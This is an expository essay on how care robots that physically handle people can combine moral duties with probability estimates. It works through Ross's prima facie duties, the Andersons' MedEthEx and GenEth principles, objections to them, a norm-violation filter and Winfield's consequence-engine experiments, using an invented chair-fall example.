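# How robots that act on people combine moral duties with estimates of risk

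## Duties, risk and robots that touch people

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave acceptably towards people. It draws on artificial intelligence and moral philosophy, and differs from computer ethics, which mostly concerns what people do with machines. Some of the work deals with software that gives advice, and some with robots that act on human bodies, such as those that lift a patient out of bed, steady someone who is walking, hold a confused person back from a stairwell or give out medicine. Most people believe that one must not do certain things to another person, such as injure them or handle them against their will. Designers of these robots have to reconcile such duties with the fact that a robot can only estimate what its next movement will do.

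The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorts ethical agents into four classes. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences for someone, intended or not. It need not contain any ethics; a watch counts if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety built into its design, like an aircraft alarm that warns the pilot of approaching ground. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to information about the situation to work out what to do, including when the principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentions and free will; the standard example is a normal adult human.

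In a care home, a walking frame is an ethical impact agent. A lifting robot whose motors cannot press harder than a fixed force is an implicit ethical agent. The robot becomes an explicit ethical agent once its program represents, say, a duty not to injure and a duty to help, and compares the available actions under both. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and that an explicit agent might merely act as if it had principles. This makes the engineering easier, because engineers can ask whether a robot's choices are good without first settling whether it understands anything.

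Moor thought researchers should aim to build explicit ethical agents, but in 2009 he wrote that sophisticated ones still existed only in science fiction. Researchers have since built modest ones for narrow tasks. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) describe their program as explicitly ethical in Moor's sense. They tested it on an imaginary automated library.

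### Why touching differs from advising

A program that recommends the wrong medicine can do great harm, but a person usually decides whether to follow the recommendation. A robot that grips someone's arm acts on the body directly, with no person in between, so the contact itself can injure. For example, a grip firm enough to stop a fall can also leave a bruise.

The person can also refuse, and a refusal matters even when the robot's judgement is good. Moor gives the example of a robot competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal. He thinks she would still be justified in wanting to decide for herself. The same reasoning presumably applies more strongly when a robot would seize someone by the arm.

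A robot can also do wrong by keeping still. If a man falls within its reach and it does nothing, he hits the floor. The first of science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics forbids a robot both to injure a human being and to let one come to harm through inaction. Moor points out that a robot that thoroughly obeyed the second half might have to roam the world preventing harm, and that a robot assistant might keep interfering with its owner's plans, since most plans involve some risk. Without the second half, though, the law would permit a robot to let the man fall.

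### Duties that give way and duties that do not

A duty is a requirement to act in a certain way that does not depend only on whether doing so gives the best results. A nurse who has promised to sit with a patient has a duty to do so, even if she could do slightly more good elsewhere.

Consequentialism holds that only results make an action right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates this view with a surgeon who has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If the choice has no other important consequences, consequentialism requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient. Many people take this as evidence that something besides results must count. Opposing theories, in which duties count independently of results, are called deontological, from the Greek word for duty.

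Deontologists disagree about whether any duties are absolute, meaning that no amount of benefit can outweigh them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) gives the example of traditional Roman Catholic moral theology, which holds that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Other deontologists would allow breaking even a grave prohibition when nothing else will avert a catastrophe.

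The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a gentler conception of duty in *The Right and the Good* (1930), which has had a large influence on machine ethics. A prima facie duty binds unless a stronger duty in the situation overrides it. Ross argues that someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the appointment if doing so could prevent a serious accident, because relieving distress is in those circumstances "more of a duty". He does not think a small surplus of good justifies breaking a promise, as when keeping it would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else.

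Ross lists several such duties: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not injuring others. He holds that the duty not to injure is distinct from the duty to do good and more stringent, so in general we may not kill one person to keep another alive, or steal from one to give alms to another. He also thinks a duty still matters when it is overridden, so a person who rightly breaks a promise feels compunction and owes the other party some amends.

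All this suits care work rather well. The trouble for an engineer is that Ross offers no procedure for finding out which duty is the stronger. One studies the situation and forms a considered opinion, "it is never more", much as one judges whether a poem is beautiful on the whole. A programmer has to put something definite where Ross put judgement. (Ross also uses the words "absolute duty" for whatever one ought to do once everything has been weighed, which is nearly the reverse of the sense given above.)

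### Where probability comes in

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five established meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. Here, "risk" means both the probability and the severity of a harm, kept as separate numbers because this is more useful for a robot that handles people. A one-in-ten chance of a bruise and a one-in-two-hundred chance of a broken hip are therefore different risks, even if multiplying probability by severity gives the same result for both.

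Expected utility is the arithmetic in question. It is the sum, over everything that might happen, of the probability of each outcome times its value:

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

A lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 10 units of utility, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5. The standard theory of rational choice recommends the action with the highest expected utility, and many consequentialists follow this rule under uncertainty.

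Moral duties are hard to fit into a calculation of risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk compares throwing a brick at a person from a high building with throwing one down without first checking whether anybody is below. The two acts differ morally, but it is not obvious how a calculation of probabilities could express the difference. The entry also stresses the difference between risks that people accept and risks that others impose on them. A one-in-ten chance of bruising a man is morally different if he has told the robot to keep away than if he has asked it for an arm to lean on.

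A robot can only estimate the probability that holding someone will injure them. A designer who wants to give it a duty not to injure people must therefore specify what that duty requires when injury is possible but not certain.

The strictest answer forbids any action that might injure someone. Every grip has some chance of causing injury, so a robot under this rule could never touch a person. Kolker and colleagues, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, reject such a rule as too restrictive. Outside robotics, a ban on every action that slightly raises somebody's chance of death would likewise rule out driving through a town. The most lenient answer forbids only actions that are certain to injure. Almost nothing is certain to injure, so this rule would allow a robot to pull a frail woman upright by one wrist even with a 90% chance of dislocating it.

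Most people accept some risks of harming others and reject others. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, contrasts driving with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, which nearly everyone would call unacceptable, with driving at a chance of 1 in 1 billion, which people have to accept if anyone is to drive at all. Philosophers still dispute where the line falls and whether it should be based on probability at all. Researchers in machine ethics were late to take up the question. Kolker and colleagues cite a survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, covering systems built up to 2020, in which few designers had dealt with uncertain outcomes at all.

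### The chair case

An invented example lets us compare the methods on equal terms. A man in a care home starts to get up unsteadily from his chair. A robot beside him can hold him or stand back. A real robot might also speak to him, offer an arm or call a nurse, but the example leaves these options out to keep the conflict clear. Its numbers are also invented, and finding real ones is a separate and difficult problem.

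| Action | Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand back | Serious fall | 0.04 | −100 | −4 |
| Stand back | No harm | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | No injury | 0.893 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | Bruise from the grip | 0.10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Hold | Serious fall anyway | 0.005 | −100 | −0.5 |
| Hold | Serious injury from the grip | 0.002 | −100 | −0.2 |

Standing back has an expected value of −4 and holding the man has an expected value of −1.2, so a robot that maximises expected utility holds him. This result is fairly robust to the weight given to a bruise, which would have to rise from 5 to 33, a third of the weight of a serious injury, before the two actions had equal expected value.

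Someone who starts from the duty not to injure will read the same table differently. Holding the man cuts the chance of serious harm from 0.04 to 0.007, but it raises the chance that the robot itself injures him from zero to 0.102. Nearly all of those injuries are bruises, and if only serious injuries count as breaches of the duty, the chance of a breach drops to 0.002. People therefore have to decide which harms the duty covers before they argue about how much risk is acceptable under it, and here that decision changes the probability of a breach by a factor of about fifty.

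The man will get up again after lunch and again tomorrow, so the robot faces a series of choices. Engineers often model such a series as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. In the care home, the states could be "seated", "half risen and swaying" and "on the floor", the actions could be holding the man and standing back, and a fall could carry a large negative reward. A policy specifies which action the robot takes in each state, for example "stand back while he is seated, hold him when he sways".

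A risk that looks negligible for one action may not look negligible for a policy, because small risks accumulate. If the man rises a hundred times and the risks are independent, a robot that always holds him has about an 18 per cent chance of causing at least one serious grip injury. If it always stands back, the chance of at least one serious fall is about 98 per cent.

In version A of the case, the man has said nothing about being touched. In version B, he has told the robot not to touch him, and he is competent, meaning that he understands what may happen and can decide for himself. The probabilities and values in the table are the same in both versions, so a method that uses only the table must treat him the same way in both. For the refusal to make a difference, the designer has to add it separately, as another duty with a weight, as a prohibition, or as a fact about who has the right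 to decide.

Five families of method offer the robot a way to choose, and a sixth view opposes the grading of duties altogether.

- Methods that weigh duties by degree give each action a number for how strongly it satisfies or violates each duty, and learn from ethicists' judgements of sample cases which differences between those numbers should settle the choice.
- Methods that predict danger use a consequence engine, a module that simulates each available action and scores the danger to people, so that the robot can take the safest.
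- Methods with a risk limit fix a maximum permitted probability that an action or plan breaks a duty, and search for the best policy that stays within it.
- Methods that minimise expected violation multiply the weight of the duties broken in each outcome by that outcome's probability, add up the results and pick the action or policy with the lowest total.
- Hypothetical retrospection, Hansson's procedure, judges a choice by whether one could defend it looking back from each of its possible outcomes, the bad ones included.
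- Opponents of grading hold that a duty is not a quantity to trade against others, and would have the designer test the robot's reasons for acting, using deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

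## Weighing duties by degree, with rules learned from ethicists

Ross left the choice between conflicting duties to considered opinion. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have tried to derive a rule from such opinions. Ethicists who cannot write down a ranking of duties may still agree about what to do in a particular case. The Andersons therefore collect cases on which ethicists agree and use a learning program to search for a rule that fits them all.

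*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program the Andersons built before they turned to Ross and named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. The user entered how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person, on a scale from −2 to 2, and how likely that was, which the program converted to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results. The Andersons gave up on utilitarianism because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Their later program, MedEthEx, uses a similar five-point scale for duties but has no separate entry for likelihood.

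### MedEthEx

MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, should the worker try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal? Three duties apply: nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy (letting people decide what happens to their own bodies). An ethicist gives each action a degree for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for the fullest satisfaction, and says which action is right.

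The program learned from four cases. The numbers in brackets are the degrees for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order. The last column shows the right action's degrees minus the wrong action's.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
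| 2. Refuses a drug that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3. Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| 4. Refuses safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

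From these four cases, the program learned that the worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. This dilemma has only 18 possible cases on the scale, and the rule also settles the other 14. The rule gives harm more weight than lost benefit, as Ross did, although nobody had programmed that in.

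### How GenEth learns a principle

MedEthEx needed its list of duties in advance. GenEth, the general tool that Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, present, builds the list up as an ethicist enters cases. It represents a dilemma like this:

- A feature is something morally relevant about an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. An integer records how far the feature is present (positive) or absent (negative).
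- Every feature brings a duty either to maximise it or to minimise it. The degree of a duty to maximise is the feature's own integer, and for a duty to minimise the sign flips.
- An action is a list of degrees, one for each duty.
- A case compares two actions. GenEth subtracts the worse action's degrees from the better one's to get a positive case, and swaps the actions to get a negative case.
- A principle is a set of alternative clauses, each with a lower bound for every difference.

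Each clause *j* has a lower bound vᵢⱼ for every duty *i*. The bound applies to Δdᵢ, which is action *a*'s degree for that duty minus action *b*'s. Action *a* is preferable to *b* if, in at least one clause, Δdᵢ ≥ vᵢⱼ for every duty. A bound set at the lowest possible difference has no effect, since every pair of actions meets it.

The Andersons' worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. In case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The duties, in order, are to prevent collisions, to stay in lane and to respect the driver's autonomy. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist would leave the driver alone, so subtracting the scores for taking control gives a positive case of (0, 0, 2). The negative case is (0, 0, −2).

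All the degrees so far lie between −1 and 1, so differences run from −2 to 2. GenEth begins with the most permissive principle, (−2, −2, −2), under which every action is preferable to every other. This principle admits the negative case, so the program raises the bounds until the principle excludes it. Raising the autonomy bound to −1 is enough, which gives (−2, −2, −1).

In case 2, the driver keeps wandering in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). This time the ethicist wants the car to take over, so the positive case is the first score minus the second, (0, 2, −2), and the negative case is the reverse, (0, −2, 2). The old principle's autonomy bound wrongly excludes the positive case and accepts the negative one.

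So GenEth goes back to (−2, −2, −2) and raises the bounds again. To exclude both negative cases it needs a bound of −1 on lane-keeping and −1 on autonomy. But (−2, −1, −1) also excludes the new positive case, so the program adds another clause to catch it. In that clause it raises the lane bound to 1, since at 0 the negative version of case 1 would still get in. The result is:

(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1

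Roughly, the car should respect the driver unless taking over would keep it in lane noticeably better.

This approach has advantages for a robot that people must trust, because anyone who wants to know why it did something can look up the clause that decided the action and the ethicists' cases behind that clause. GenEth also detects contradictions. If two cases have the same degrees but opposite answers, the ethicist has to name a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. For example, a designer who entered versions A and B of the chair case with harm as the only feature, and gave them different answers, would have to add the man's refusal as a second feature.

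### The eldercare robot

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, applied the method to a simulated robot and a real one that assist an elderly person. The robot can charge its battery, fetch medicine and remind the person to take it, engage someone who has not moved for a while, warn that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go and wait for a task. None of these actions involves lifting or holding anyone.

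*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) sets out the decision procedure in full. The robot first reduces what it senses to ten yes/no perceptions, such as "low battery", "refused medication" and "ignored warning". A decision tree, a branching series of questions about those perceptions, then rates how far every action satisfies or violates each of seven duties. The project's ethicist supplied the examples used to build the tree. Finally the robot sorts the actions with a learned principle of ten clauses and performs whichever comes first.

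Suppose it is time for the person's medicine, the robot has given a reminder, the person has refused, and the battery is full. The table lists the actions in the order the robot ranks them. It leaves out the duties on inactivity and lack of interaction because every action scores 0 on both.

| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
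| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait for a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning ranks above notifying because the two differ only on autonomy, which a warning violates less. Both rank above waiting for a task because of a clause about harm. This clause favors an action that scores at least 1 higher on avoiding harm, no more than 1 lower on keeping commitments, no more than 2 lower on doing good and no lower on preventing immobility, regardless of its score on autonomy.

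The degrees change with the situation. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, gives another example, in which reminding scores 1 for keeping commitments, the other five actions score −1, and reminding ranks first.

### Turning a 4 per cent risk into an integer

There is no probability anywhere in this procedure. The perceptions are yes or no, and the degrees are whole numbers. Anderson and Anderson did this on purpose. They call time and probability "meta-features", which affect the values of features without belonging in the principle, and they leave them to whatever component works out those values. (They also wonder whether clauses might one day carry probabilities, to reflect how large a majority of ethicists agreed on the training cases. That would measure doubt about ethics, though, and not the chance that somebody falls.)

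This is a sensible division of labour, but it makes the other component's task hard. In the chair case, standing back leaves a 4 per cent chance of a serious fall, which that component has to convert into an integer.

MedEthEx's definitions help somewhat. A score of −2 for nonmaleficence means that an action "will likely cause severe harm" that could have been prevented, and 0 means that it is not likely to cause or prevent harm. A 4 per cent chance is not likely in the ordinary sense, so standing back scores 0 if the definitions are read literally. But a designer might reasonably assign −2 to any serious injury with a probability above 1 per cent. Another might take one degree off that score because the probability is low, and assign −1.

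To see what hangs on this, suppose that the robot borrows MedEthEx's principle. When written out as clauses, it makes one action preferable to another if the action is:

- at least 3 better on autonomy; or
- no more than 1 worse on harm, 3 worse on benefit and 1 worse on autonomy; or
- at least 1 better on harm and no more than 2 worse on autonomy; or
- at least 3 better on benefit and no more than 2 worse on autonomy.

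In version A, the man has said nothing about being touched. Suppose holding him scores −1 on autonomy, standing back scores 1, and both score 0 on benefit. Suppose also that the designer counts only serious injuries as harm, and treats the 0.7 per cent chance that holding him causes one as 0.

| Harm degree for standing back | Hold minus stand back | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, −2) | Stand back |
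| −1 | (1, 0, −2) | Tie |
| −2 | (2, 0, −2) | Hold |

The man's risk is the same in every row. At −1, the clause about harm supports holding him and the clause about small differences supports standing back, so the principle gives no answer. The 1 per cent threshold gives the bottom row, and a 5 per cent threshold would give the top one. The method does not specify which threshold to use, which is a serious gap because the threshold largely determines what this robot does. A finer scale would make the jumps smaller, but the ethicists would have to judge more cases.

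In version B the man is competent and has told the robot to keep off. If standing back now scores 2 on autonomy and holding scores −2, the difference of 4 satisfies the autonomy clause, so the robot stands back whatever the harm degrees are. I think the method works best here, because the man's refusal decides the outcome without the designer having to invent a huge weight for it.

However, the result depends on which principle the designer borrows. The eldercare robot's harm clause gives autonomy no weight, so a robot with that principle would hold the man against his will if standing back scored even one degree worse on harm. The ethicist taught that robot about warnings and phone calls, without considering whether it should grab anyone. A robot that holds people needs to be taught with its own cases about grips, falls and refusals.

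### When two clauses disagree

The tie in the table is a symptom of a more general problem. From all six of the Andersons' driving cases, GenEth learned a principle under which an action is preferable if it is:

- at least 1 better at staying in lane; or
- at least 1 better at preventing a collision; or
- at least 1 better at preventing imminent harm to persons; or
- at least 1 better at keeping to the speed limit and no more than 1 worse at preventing harm; or
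- no more than 1 worse on each of lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and preventing harm.

This fits every training case. But if the car can avoid an object only by leaving its lane, staying is preferable under the lane clause and swerving is preferable under the collision clause. The same conflict arises if the object is a pedestrian, because the lane clause sets no limit on harm. Liao and colleagues stipulate that when each of two actions is preferable to the other under some clause, neither is ethically preferable. The car would then have no ethical reason to leave its lane to spare a pedestrian, which is plainly not what the ethicists meant.

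In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson suggests that if competing duties are very closely tied, the machine can simply pick either when time runs out. That seems fine for close calls, but choosing between obeying a lane marking and protecting a pedestrian is not a close call.

Ties can also put actions in the wrong order. Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can define a transitive ranking, meaning that if *a* ranks at least as high as *b*, and *b* at least as high as *c*, then *a* ranks at least as high as *c*. The six-case principle's ranking is not transitive. For example, three actions could have these degrees for collision, lane and autonomy, and equal degrees on everything else: A (0, 0, −1), B (1, −1, 0) and C (0, 0, 1). A ties with B, and B ties with C, yet C is strictly better than A, as in driving case 1. A sorting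 routine that compares only neighbours could leave A at the top of the list.

More cases would help. Suppose the ethicists agree that a car should leave its lane for an empty shoulder to avoid an object. If swerving scores 1 on collision and −1 on lane, and staying scores the reverse, the positive case is (2, −2). The negative case, (−2, 2), satisfies both the lane clause and the last clause, so GenEth would have to tighten them, for instance by requiring the action to be no more than 1 worse at preventing collisions. Swerving would then win this case outright. The tie would remain where each action is better by only one degree, so resolving the pedestrian example would take another case.

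The Andersons acknowledge that six cases do not cover all of driving. Their five duties and the ranges they use allow 18,225 combinations of differences, though many would never occur on a road. GenEth suggests kinds of cases that might refine a principle. An engineer could go further and search for pairs of clauses that can contradict each other, then ask the ethicists about those conflicts before the machine encounters them.

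### Hooker and Kim's objections

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, agree with the Andersons that machines need duties as well as a tally of benefits, but they object to learning the duties from ethicists' intuitions. They write that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments suggest intuitions shift with morally irrelevant details. They also doubt that professional ethicists do better than other people. Their evidence for this is indirect because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the survey they cite compared ethicists' behaviour with their own beliefs.

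One of their examples goes straight to the numbers. A patient refuses a medicine that would make him a little more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to tell an overseer. The Andersons' approach scores notifying as (0, 1, −2) and not notifying as (0, −1, 2), so the patient gets his way. Hooker and Kim see no violation of autonomy here. The patient may prefer that nobody tells the overseer, but telling does not in itself stop him from doing anything. If they are right, the −2 for notifying in the eldercare table is questionable too. (They would replace such scores with tests of the reasons behind an action.)

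Susan Anderson replies in the 2021 interview that applied ethicists who know a domain have an expertise that others lack. The Andersons also limit their work to domains where ethicists agree, and they say machines should not make decisions that ethicists disagree about. They have compared GenEth's answers with those of five ethicists in what they call an Ethical Turing Test.

That policy is reasonable for medicine reminders, but Hooker and Kim point out that not making a choice is itself a choice. In the chair case, a robot that declines to decide whether to hold the man ends up not holding him. Its designers must either settle the disagreement beforehand or keep the robot away from people who might fall. By 2021 Susan Anderson had accepted another way to settle some disagreements. She would let the public's majority view decide what driverless cars do when someone may die, because the cars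 would probably reduce deaths overall.

Hooker and Kim's other objection is that the scoring makes the value of a person's autonomy depend on how many people would gain from violating it, and they see no reason why it should. Suppose a company can benefit 10,000 people by testifying falsely against a manager and sending her to prison. If each beneficiary adds 1 to the score for beneficence, they argue, the system must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to prevent the false testimony. If only one shareholder stood to gain, −2 would be enough.

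This would be a strong objection to a method that added up the degrees. The Andersons' principles do not. Under MedEthEx's autonomy clause, an action that is 3 better on autonomy wins however much worse it is on benefit, so the score has no need to grow. Anderson and Anderson also refer to a formal proof of theirs from 2006 that linear weights cannot capture how duties relate. Cases 1 and 3 in the MedEthEx table are enough to see why. Give harm, benefit and autonomy the positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The right action must come out ahead in both cases, so:

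Case 1: −4w₁ − 4w₂ + 3w₃ > 0, which means 3w₃ > 4(w₁ + w₂)

Case 3: 2w₁ + 2w₂ − 2w₃ > 0, which means w₁ + w₂ > w₃

Together these require 3w₃ > 4w₃, which is impossible for a positive weight.

The argument depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 7 instead of 2, the weights 1.1, 0.7 and 1 would reproduce MedEthEx's answers in all 18 cases. So weights can work if someone inflates the score for autonomy, but Hooker and Kim find that kind of adjustment arbitrary, and clauses don't need it.

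Part of their worry remains. Anderson and colleagues count the number of people affected as part of a duty's degree, so somebody still has to decide how much 10,000 beneficiaries should add. MedEthEx learned its autonomy clause from a case in which a patient refused treatment for himself and no large group of other people stood to benefit. Whether a similar clause would protect the manager depends on the cases that ethicists supply, and therefore on their intuitions. The clause also makes a fully autonomous refusal absolute within its domain, which fits a little awkwardly with Susan Anderson's view that no duty should be absolute.

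Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit's model also learns from cases, but it learns how reasons of different strengths combine to make an action required, forbidden or permissible.

### Real numbers instead of integers

A robot's grip varies continuously, so a scale with five steps is a poor fit for it. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose measuring compliance with each norm as a real number. For norm *i*, a function φᵢ is zero or positive when the robot complies and negative when it does not, and its size gives the severity of the violation. The total violation is a weighted sum:

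Ψ = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

A filter sits between the robot's ordinary controller and its motors. If the controller proposes action u₀, the filter chooses the action *u* that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ

The first term keeps the robot close to its original plan, and η sets how strongly the filter corrects violations. Suppose the controller plans to grip the man's arm with a force of 40 newtons and a norm against bruising sets a limit of 30, so φ = 30 − u, with a weight of 1. At η = 10 the filter reduces the grip to 35 newtons, which still violates the norm. At η = 20 it reaches 30. The correction is smooth, but a designer who wants the limit to hold has to make η large enough.

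The weighted sum also brings back the problem with linear weights. With MedEthEx's degrees as the values of φ, case 1 requires 2w₁ + 2w₂ < w₃ and case 3 requires w₃ < w₁ + w₂, and no positive weights satisfy both. A designer could avoid this with a φ that treats overriding a fully autonomous refusal as a much larger violation, but someone would have to justify how much larger.

The filter can add a separate penalty for uncertainty, ρΩ, where Ω is 1 minus the probability of the most likely verdict on whether an action is admissible. This makes the robot more cautious when it is unsure, but Ω doesn't depend on how severe the harm would be. If Ω were calculated directly from the probabilities in the chair case, with any injury counting as inadmissible, it would be 0.04 for standing back and 0.107 for holding. Holding would get the larger penalty, mostly because of the risk of bruises. A version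 for planning ahead avoids this by taking the expected value of Ψ over future states, so it is similar to the methods that minimise expected violation.

Batzorig and colleagues have tested the filter only in simulation. When four simulated agents crossed a shared space, the full version cut near-collisions from 18.7 to 2.4 per cent of time steps, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 96.4 to 91.5 per cent. The norm in this test was a minimum distance, which is easy to write as a function. For norms that are implicit or contested, they suggest learning φ from human feedback. A care robot's designers would then again have to ask people how bad it is to hold a man who has said no.

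## Predicting dangers and choosing the safest outcome for the person

The Andersons' principles compare the harms of different actions, but some other component has to predict those harms. The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol started with that component. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot with a consequence engine, which tests each available action in a simulation of the robot and its surroundings before the robot moves.

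### How the engine chooses

Suppose a robot and a woman are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot can bear left, go straight on, bear right or stop. The engine simulates all four actions and gives each a danger score for the robot and another for the woman. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | What happens |
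|---|---|---|---|
| Bear left | 0 | 10 | She falls in |
| Straight on | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Bear right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into her |
| Stop | 0 | 10 | She falls in |

The robot then applies an ordered rule:

- If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, take an action that is safe for the robot.
- Otherwise, take the action that is least unsafe for the person.

Here the woman's score depends on what the robot does, so the second clause applies and the robot bears right. The robot's progress towards its own destination affects only its choice among the actions the rule allows.

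Winfield and colleagues note that this closely matches Asimov's first law. The robot normally avoids colliding with people, but it will collide with someone to keep her from greater harm.

### Robots standing in for people

The experiments used small wheeled robots called e-pucks, one of which played the human. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. The "human" could not sense the hole and drove straight towards it, but it swerved to avoid obstacles, so the ethical robot could save it by getting in its way. Every half second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves.

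The code added up weighted scores, including a pull towards the robot's goal and a stronger pull towards any "human" in danger, rather than containing the if-then rule as written above. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that such a sum behaves like the rule when the weights are suitable.

When there was one "human" in the arena, the robot diverted it from the hole in every run. Winfield and colleagues then added a second "human" at the same distance from the hole and ran the experiment 33 times. According to Winfield's blog post about the work (2014), the robot saved both in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14. It therefore saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs.

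In those 14 runs, the robot had time to save one of the two "humans", but it set off towards one, turned towards the other almost at once, and reached neither. The engine chose again every half second with no memory of its last choice, and it favoured neither "human" when both were in equal danger. The robot succeeded in other runs because the robots' starting positions and times always varied slightly, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one "human" first.

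Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for choosing between the two because they thought it should be based on ethics, not engineering. This is reasonable if the question is whom to save. But the robot also failed to stick to a choice, and a designer could fix that by having it pick one at random and keep to it. Few ethicists would object, since otherwise both fall in. The problem would be worse for a robot that touches people. If it reconsidered its grip twice a second, it could take hold of a man as he stood up and let go while he was leaning on it.

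### From scores to an order of priority

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine so that its priorities were explicit, partly to make the program easier to verify formally. They replaced the weighted sum with a series of filters:

1. For each action, add up the severity of the predicted outcomes for humans. Keep only the actions with the lowest total.
2. Among those, add up the severity for robots and again keep the lowest.
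3. Of the remaining actions, take the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

An action that is worse for humans drops out at the first step, however good it would be for the robot or its task.

The order of priority applies only between humans and robots. Harms to different humans are added together, which gives odd results with the scores above. The robot would bump into two people (a total of 8) to keep another from falling into the hole (10), but it would not bump into three (12). Three low-speed collisions therefore count for more than a fall that could kill someone. A designer could avoid this by giving the fall a much higher score or by comparing the most serious harms first.

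Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the work to humanoid NAO robots and added obedience to orders. Their engine scores a person's safety by the person's predicted final distance *d* from the danger:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives a safety value of about 0.08 at the danger and 0.92 half a metre away. If the person's safety is 0.75 or lower, the engine ignores everything else. Above 0.75, it considers the robot's own safety and whether the robot is obeying an order.

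In four experiments, a second NAO robot played the human. The first robot kept away from a dangerous place when nobody needed it there, but went there when the "human" ordered it to. When the "human" walked towards danger, the robot blocked the way, even though this took it closer to the danger than the "human" got. In the last experiment, it blocked the "human" before obeying an order to go elsewhere.

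### A robot that proposes its own rescues

A module that only vetoes bad actions can't help if the robot's ordinary controller never proposes a good one. The e-puck engine got round this by testing a whole grid of positions, which would take too long in a less simplified setting. In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, presented a separate ethical layer that makes its own plans. It has four modules:

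- A simulation module predicts the result of each task that the controller suggests.
- A decision module compares the results, and calls for more options if every task would leave the person too close to danger.
- A planner then proposes three points on the person's predicted path where the robot could step in. The first is the earliest point it can reach in time.
- A recorder logs the positions, options, scores and reasoning behind each decision.

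The decision module compares options by the person's distance from danger, then by obedience to any order, and then by the robot's own safety. If options are still tied and danger is far off, it chooses the one with the longer wait at the meeting point, which leaves room for error. If danger is close, it chooses the one with the shorter walk, because the robot might fall over.

Each stage has a threshold. If two options both keep the person far enough from danger, the module treats them as equal and moves on to the next consideration. This changes the 2014 rule, under which even a tiny difference in the person's safety decides the choice.

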